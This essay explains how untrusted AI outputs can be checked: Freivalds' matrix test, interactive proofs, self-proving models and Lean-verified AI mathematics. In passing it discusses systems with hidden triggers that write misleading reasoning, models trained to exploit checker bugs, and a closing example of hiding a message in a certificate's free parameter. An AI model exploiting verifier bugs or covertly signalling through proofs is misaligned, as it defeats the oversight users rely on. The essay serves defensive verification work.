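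## Checking the answer instead of the system

If an answer comes with evidence that a trusted checker can test, the user needs a guarantee only about the checker. The checker must accept no wrong answer, or accept each wrong answer with at most a stated probability. The guarantee for accepted answers holds even if the system that produced them has a hidden trigger, recognises every test and writes misleading reasoning. This is the strongest model-agnostic guarantee, but it is available only for tasks with a suitable checker.

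### A random test for a matrix product

Suppose a system multiplies two matrices A and B, each a table of numbers with n rows and n columns, and returns a matrix C. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check whether C = AB without repeating the multiplication.

1. Choose a list r of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives ABr.
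3. Multiply C by r, and accept if the two lists are the same.

A correct product always passes. To bound how often a wrong one passes, let D = AB − C. The checker accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero. Because C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. Once the other bits of the random vector r are fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dr by d, so at most one of the two values makes that entry zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most one half.

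For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the system returns 51 instead of 50, the check catches the error when r is (0, 1) or (1, 1) and misses it when r is (0, 0) or (1, 0).

With 20 independent lists, a wrong product passes every round with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. Each round multiplies a table by a list three times, at about n² steps each. For n = 10,000, the 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, while the ordinary method of computing the product takes a trillion, about 167 times as many. For n below 60, recomputing the product takes fewer steps than the 20 rounds.

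A single round is enough if the checker draws each entry of r from the whole numbers between 0 and 1,048,575 instead of using bits. At most one of those values of rⱼ can hide the error, so the chance of missing it is again at most one in 1,048,576. The check then takes about 300 million steps, though the numbers involved are larger.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, even a correct product can fail the check, and a checker that allows small differences will also accept small errors. The proof also assumes that the system doesn't know r before it returns C. In the example above, a system that knew r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C.

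Each wrong product has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing, but the probability that a product that passes is wrong can be much higher. If a system returns only wrong products, every product that passes is wrong, even though at most about one in a million will pass.

### Proof by questioning

In Freivalds' check, the system sends one message and the checker does the rest. An interactive proof allows a longer exchange between a prover, which makes a claim, and a verifier, which asks questions and then accepts or rejects. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff developed the idea in the 1980s. In the standard definition given in *State of the Art Report* (2023), the verifier has to run in polynomial time and the prover can have unlimited computing power. The exchange must meet two conditions:

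- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small stated probability, whatever strategy it uses.

In a classic example, the prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. Checking every relabelling could take far too long, so the verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it was.

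If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one a shuffled copy came from. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copies have identical distributions and the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is one in 1,048,576. A dishonest prover can't reliably cheat because, like the evaluator searching for a hidden trigger, it can't tell identical distributions apart.

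Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. An interactive proof can therefore show that a ReLU network has no counterexample, even if no short written certificate exists. An honest prover might need an unrealistic amount of time to answer the verifier's questions, but for some computations the extra work is small. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes protocols in which the prover takes only a constant or logarithmic factor longer than the original computation.

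Some protocols have a weaker form of soundness. *VRMaaS* (2026) explains that a "proof" is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an "argument" is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. An argument usually depends on a cryptographic assumption, so a prover that could break the assumption could get the verifier to accept false claims.

### Models trained to prove their answers

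In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed training a neural network to act as the prover. A self-proving model answers a question and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. In their experiment, a small transformer learned to find the greatest common divisor (the largest number that divides both) of two whole numbers and to prove its answer.

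For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The model can prove it by supplying two further numbers, −1 and 3, for which

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 6. Therefore, no common divisor can be larger than 6. This check uses no random numbers and never accepts a wrong answer.

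The model can learn by imitating exchanges that the verifier accepted, or by receiving a reward whenever the verifier accepts. Neither kind of training affects soundness, which depends only on the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that self-proving models combine two different standards. Soundness must hold against every prover, but the model's ability to convince the verifier is measured over a distribution of inputs. In symbols, for a small number s and a distribution D:

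- for every input x and every prover, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer to x is at most s;
- for inputs drawn from D, the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability at least 1 − β.

The first statement is a worst-case guarantee. The second is an average, which an evaluator has to estimate by testing. Suppose the verifier accepts the model's answers to 2,850 of 3,000 questions drawn at random from some distribution. With 95% confidence, the acceptance rate on that distribution is at least about 94%. A hidden trigger could still reduce the rate to zero in real use. The user would then receive no accepted answers, but the verifier would still not accept a wrong one.

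People wrote the verifier for this experiment, and few tasks have one so simple. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are themselves trained networks. Training the verifier extends the approach to more tasks, but there is normally no proof that a trained verifier rejects every wrong answer, so the user has to estimate its error rate, as with any other grader.

Training a model to write checkable proofs can also make it worse at finding correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution as a proof that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. The paper argues against including correctness in the definition of checkability, because a model can be wrong on some problems and still give correct, checkable proofs on others.

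### Checking a learned model with less data

An untrusted prover can also help someone check the result of training. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff studied this in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) explains the motivation, which is that checking a training run by repeating it can take too much data and computing power.

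Suppose a company sells a medical test that predicts illness whenever a blood measurement is above a threshold. The company claims that its threshold gives the wrong prediction for 20% of patients and that no other threshold does better. A buyer can check the first claim on a random sample of patients. The second claim covers every possible threshold, but the company can help prove it.

The company names a value *a* such that 20% of all patients are ill and measure below *a*, and another 20% are healthy and measure above *a*. A threshold at or above *a* misses all the ill patients below *a*, while a lower threshold gives a false alarm for all the healthy patients above *a*. Every threshold is therefore wrong for at least 20% of patients. The buyer needs to estimate only these two percentages, and the company gains nothing by lying about them.

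The lower bound on error that such a certificate proves can be as little as half the lowest error any threshold achieves. If illness were a coin toss unrelated to the measurement, every threshold would be wrong half the time, but no choice of a would give a bound above 25%.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues extended the idea to rules made of d separate thresholds. Learning a good rule requires a number of labelled examples roughly proportional to d. A verifier who accepts about twice the lowest possible error needs only about √d. For d = 10,000, that is a hundred times fewer examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

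In another of their protocols, the prover can ask for the label of any input it chooses, while the verifier needs only random labelled examples, which are usually easier to get. They also found a class of functions for which verification requires almost as many examples as learning, so a prover doesn't always help.

The conclusion is also limited to showing that a model is close to the best in its class on one distribution of inputs. The best model in the class may still be unsafe, and the distribution may change in use. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) distinguishes protocols that work for any distribution from protocols that assume the distribution is known.

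### Mathematics from the most capable models

For the most capable AI systems, answer-checking has worked best in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or programs can write proofs, and its core, the kernel, checks every step. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof was written by a student or by a model with a trillion weights.

In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. plby published a formal Lean proof of the counterexample in *Erdos90*. A reader can check that proof by running it in Lean, without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

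The October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis went further, because Anthropic and OpenAI both released Lean proofs of their own results. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day. Computational Complexity reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity.

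Claude also wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved by hand. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that the work took 11 days. The statement of the theorem takes two lines of Lean. A reader who trusts the kernel and the standard library therefore has to understand only those two lines, because the computer checks the other 13 million.

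The check still takes a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, describes an attempt to run the Fermat proof on the author's machine, which quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

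for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is harmless in one respect, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. "Every even prime number above 2 is a multiple of 100" is true, because there are no such primes, and a checker will accept a proof of it.

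Such mistakes are common even in benchmarks for AI systems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five sets of Lean problems and flagged 4,833 possible faults. Programs confirmed 398, including false statements, statements with impossible conditions and unsound axioms. On corrected problems, some systems' scores fell and others rose.

For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, people had to compare several parts of each formal statement with the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes two differences. OpenAI's paper gives a running time of

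2^O(n log log n/√(log n)),

but its Lean proof has (log log n)² in place of log log n. Either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with this weaker bound.

The second difference was that both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, reported in November that he had closed this gap for both proofs. But Novaknown quotes him as saying that whether the formal hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". Anthropic kept its statement file short so a person could read it, and used other instances of its models to compare the Lean proof with the paper.

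OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and fewer than half came with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the Lean check does not establish the conjecture. Someone who saw that the check succeeded but did not read the Lean statement could easily think the conjecture itself had been verified.

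Some statements are also too long to read quickly. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the standard library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means.

The checker can contain mistakes. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, including false ones. A separate checker called nanoda did not have that bug, but Ramana Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. A second checker still helps, because for some other bugs that Lean's developers have fixed, the standard comparison tool protected users only if they also ran an independent checker.

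These bugs matter more for AI-written proofs than for most human ones, because training that rewards a model for accepted proofs also rewards it for exploiting any bug it finds in the checker. Soundness has to hold against every prover, including one that searches for loopholes.

### Tasks without a checker

For many tasks, nobody has an easy and reliable way to check the answer. A customer can confirm that a delivery route is 90 kilometres long by adding up the distances, but that doesn't show it's the shortest route. For legal advice or a medical diagnosis, the customer may not even be able to write down a complete test of correctness. A second AI model can grade the answer, but the grader's errors weaken the guarantee.

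Cryptography can prove which model produced an answer, whether or not the task has a checker. *Neural Interactive Proofs* explains that a "proof of inference" certifies that an output is the true output of a given model on a given input. The provider typically publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights, and then proves that those weights produced the output. *VRMaaS* uses this approach for reward models, which score other models' answers, and the proof can keep the weights secret. A customer can then detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model or an untested update. But the proof certifies only that the output came from the given model, so harmful advice can be certified too.

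Even a good checker verifies only the answer it is given. A million correct matrix products do not guarantee that the next one will be correct, so the checker has to run every time. The user also needs a plan for rejected answers. A mathematician can wait for another attempt, but if a checker rejects an emergency braking decision, the car still has to do something immediately. In such cases, how often the model's answers pass the check affects safety as well as convenience.

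A correct answer can also have effects that the specification doesn't cover. A program proven to sort every list correctly might still delete the user's files, unless the specification forbids it. Xena describes running the 13 million lines of Fermat code in an isolated environment for this reason.

The evidence can carry hidden information. For 84 and 30, the model could replace −1 and 3 with −1 + 5k and 3 − 14k for any whole number k. With k = 7, these become 34 and −95, and 34 × 84 − 95 × 30 is again 6. The verifier accepts every such pair, so a model could use k to send a message to someone who knows how to read it. A developer can prevent this by passing on only the answer or by requiring one standard pair, but must first notice that the specification allows more than one.
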